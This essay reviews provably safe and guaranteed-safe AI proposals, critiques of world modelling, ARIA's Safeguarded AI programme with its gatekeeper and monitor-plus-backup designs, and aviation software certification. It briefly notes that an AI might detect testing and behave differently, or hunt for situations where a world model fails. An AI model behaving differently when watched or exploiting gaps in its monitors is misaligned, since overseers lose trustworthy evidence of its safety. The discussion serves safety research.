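Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proving systems safe is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. People could therefore act on an untrusted AI's recommendation if it came with a proof of safety.

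Tegmark and Omohundro extend proof-carrying code from programs to physical devices. They propose "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before a device performs it. In one example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads it with drones. Under the proposed scheme, the design software would produce only designs with a safety proof, and the DNA synthesiser and drones would not run without one. The chips that run the AI would execute only certified programs. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making it illegal to deploy AI systems without quantitative safety bounds, as it already is for drugs.

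In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the really hard steps were generating the code and proving that it met its specification. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. AI agents have since made both steps much easier for ordinary software, so the specification is now the larger part of the problem.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the approach a more general form. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts:

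- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world

The result, in simplified form, is:

> the verifier accepts ⇒ in every world that the model allows, the probability of violating the specification is at most *δ*

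"Safety" here covers any important requirement, so it is broader than Alpern and Schneider's term. As with the theorems about sandboxes and checkers, it does not matter how the AI works inside. What matters far more than before is the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data |
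| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, which people test against known scientific models |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The rule about the array is close to level 5 because it holds whatever the pumps are connected to. The rule about patients needs a model from one of the middle levels.

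Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this approach to testing because relying on any test result means assuming that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. An AI might also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

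Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, replies that the models engineers use for bridges give estimates of failure rates, which nobody calls guarantees. Dickson repeats Fetzer's point that proofs apply to symbols and extends it from processors to everything a processor controls. One example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal flaws, but the check did not cover the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate to about 40%.

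A proof can also cover the physical motion and still be of little use. *Automation and Validation* describes formally verified collision-avoidance software that Cook examined while working on Amazon's drone programme. Its guarantee applied only to two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude. Cook remarks that nobody would need collision avoidance if aircraft really flew this precisely. Suppose such software predicts that one drone will pass 50 metres behind another in 30 seconds. If a tailwind adds 2 metres per second to the rear drone's speed, it will be 60 metres further on than predicted. The margin will be gone, although the theorem will still be true because it never applied to drones in wind.

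Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

> (1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With *ε* at 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, so long-running systems need extremely accurate models. The proposal's definition explicitly allows bounds on probability, though Dickson writes as if the aim were to reduce failure rates to zero. The harder problem is finding a trustworthy *ε*. An error rate measured in ordinary conditions may greatly understate how often the model is wrong when an AI searches for situations in which it fails.

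#### Biology and people

Dickson thinks the most serious threats are the hardest to model. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating years of interaction between the virus and the body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. For misinformation, a modeller could not even say whose minds to include, because anyone might repost a chatbot's answer anywhere.

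One reader objected that nobody needs the claim criticised here, because a DNA synthesiser could instead come with a proof that it never makes certain known pathogens. Such a proof is much more feasible, since the machine can compare each order with a list before it starts. The theorem would be about sequences of letters and would need no model of a body. But it would not cover new pathogens, which are what worries people about AI-designed viruses. Omohundro similarly replies that engineers do not have to verify existing complex systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. That works for a lock or a firewall, but nobody can redesign the human immune system to make such a proof possible.

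Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list everything a person might do, without predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to confirm that the system is safe in each case. For example, a proof about the pumps could allow for a nurse entering any number from 0 to 99. This avoids having to understand how nurses behave, but the longer the list, the less the system can safely do. A self-driving car that must never hit a pedestrian, however suddenly one steps out, could hardly move on a city street.

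Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument better supports the view that such models can exist than that they would be useful for certification, because somebody has to audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or intelligibility. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that using a world model at least means writing those beliefs down. They are right, and this helps reviewers know what to question, but it does not make the beliefs more likely to be true.

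#### Data about the world, and about the machine

Even with a perfect model of physics, predictions require data about initial conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physical laws, and they propose to infer those facts cautiously from observations. Dickson thinks gathering such data often takes more resources than any other part of modelling, and cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

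A buyer also needs evidence that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. Users of a chatbot that runs on a company's servers cannot inspect anything. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require continual inspections.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs well before it helped with models, and doubted that AI short of superintelligence would solve the modelling problems. The first prediction has held up well, but the second is less certain than it seemed in 2024, because AI has since advanced faster than many people in the field expected. A model written by an AI would still need to be checked against the world, which no proof kernel can do. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes the use of AI to build verified software but argues that this cannot replace work on the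 safety of the AI itself.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by Dalrymple and run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024) predicted models that would "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". The programme aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would lead to an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

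ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since changed its aims. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition to fund machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that ordinary commercial models would probably soon have most of the abilities the research was meant to develop. The programme put the £18 million set aside for the research towards software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, writes in a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and now puts more weight on making society resilient to attacks that use AI.

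The new plan for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme puts cybersecurity first. It lists eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical processes, but existing projects continue, including one on the supply of medicines.

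Starting with software has good precedent. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. Dickson also expects code verification to be valuable for power plants and waterworks, so Dickson, the critic, and ARIA's programme now agree on what to do next, though for different reasons. ARIA cites the speed of AI progress and the politics of regulation, and does not say that modelling the physical world proved too hard.

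Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices. One design in the plan pairs the main controller with a monitor and a simpler backup controller. The monitor compares what happens with what the world model predicts, and the backup takes over when they differ. For the drones, a monitor could detect the tailwind, but it would have to do so early enough for the backup to steer clear. The backup's own guarantee would also need assumptions that hold in wind.

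The plan acknowledges two of the difficulties that Dickson raised. The first is that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. The second is that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system they have. The programme, which ends in late 2027, treats both as research questions.

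### What a proof counts for in aviation

Aviation has long certified software on which lives depend. Developers usually seek approval under DO-178C, a 2011 standard. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recognises it and several supplements in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Developers assign each piece of software a level based on how critical its function is, as AIA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation* explains, and then have to show that it meets every objective for that level. The previous version, DO-178B, had 66 objectives at Level A, the most critical.

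According to HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), DO-178B covered verification (checking that software meets its requirements) but not validation (checking that the requirements are the right ones). Engineers validate the requirements in a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft. They would have to notice there that a collision-avoidance requirement assumes constant velocity, because even a flawless check of the code would not reveal the assumption.

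Under DO-178B, developers could offer a proof as evidence, but they had to convince the authority to accept it. DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, sets out when a proof counts. Developers may use proofs for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many. Military Embedded Systems describes two obligations that developers take on when proofs in SPARK, the language that Philipp's agents used, replace some of the testing. They must show that the proofs cover what the tests would have covered, and that properties proved of the source code also hold for the executable. The second obligation concerns the gap between source code and executable that CompCert and the validation of seL4's binary were meant to close.

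A third document, DO-330, covers tools. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a tool needs qualification if it automates, eliminates or reduces a process and nobody verifies its output. To qualify a tool, developers gather evidence that it can be relied on, which is hard for an opaque generator. Under this rule, a language model that writes a program does not need qualification if something else fully verifies the program. But the proof checker does, because its verdict replaces testing, unless something verifies that verdict too, for instance an independent checker.

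### Guidance on code from language models

In 2026, EASA applied the same principle to AI tools in a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization. AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Otherwise, a tool that people rely on for safety needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. A proof that a program stays inside its own memory would not count as full verification.

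More specific rules are still to come. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI covers systems that learn from data, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the agency will extend it to generative AI later. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a June workshop, lists an aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, due at the end of the year, and a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until such standards apply, developers who use language models have to work from the general rule about tools.

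Under the present rules, a certified program would enter an application for approval alongside other evidence:

| What the developer has to establish | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirements keep the aircraft safe | Safety assessment, expert review, flight tests |
| The source code meets its requirements | Proofs, reviews, tests |
| The executable keeps the properties proved of the source | Analysis of the compiled code, tests |
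| The tools gave correct results | Qualification, or independent verification of their output |

Approving each part separately may miss dangers that arise between them. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, warned that aircraft systems and air traffic systems were becoming more closely connected, which makes certification harder. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same height, and each carries a program with a proof that climbing will avoid any aircraft that holds its course. Both programs order a climb, and the aircraft collide a few hundred metres higher. Each program meets its specification, but neither proof applies, because each assumes that the other aircraft will hold its course. Ruling out the collision requires specifying and verifying the two aircraft together.
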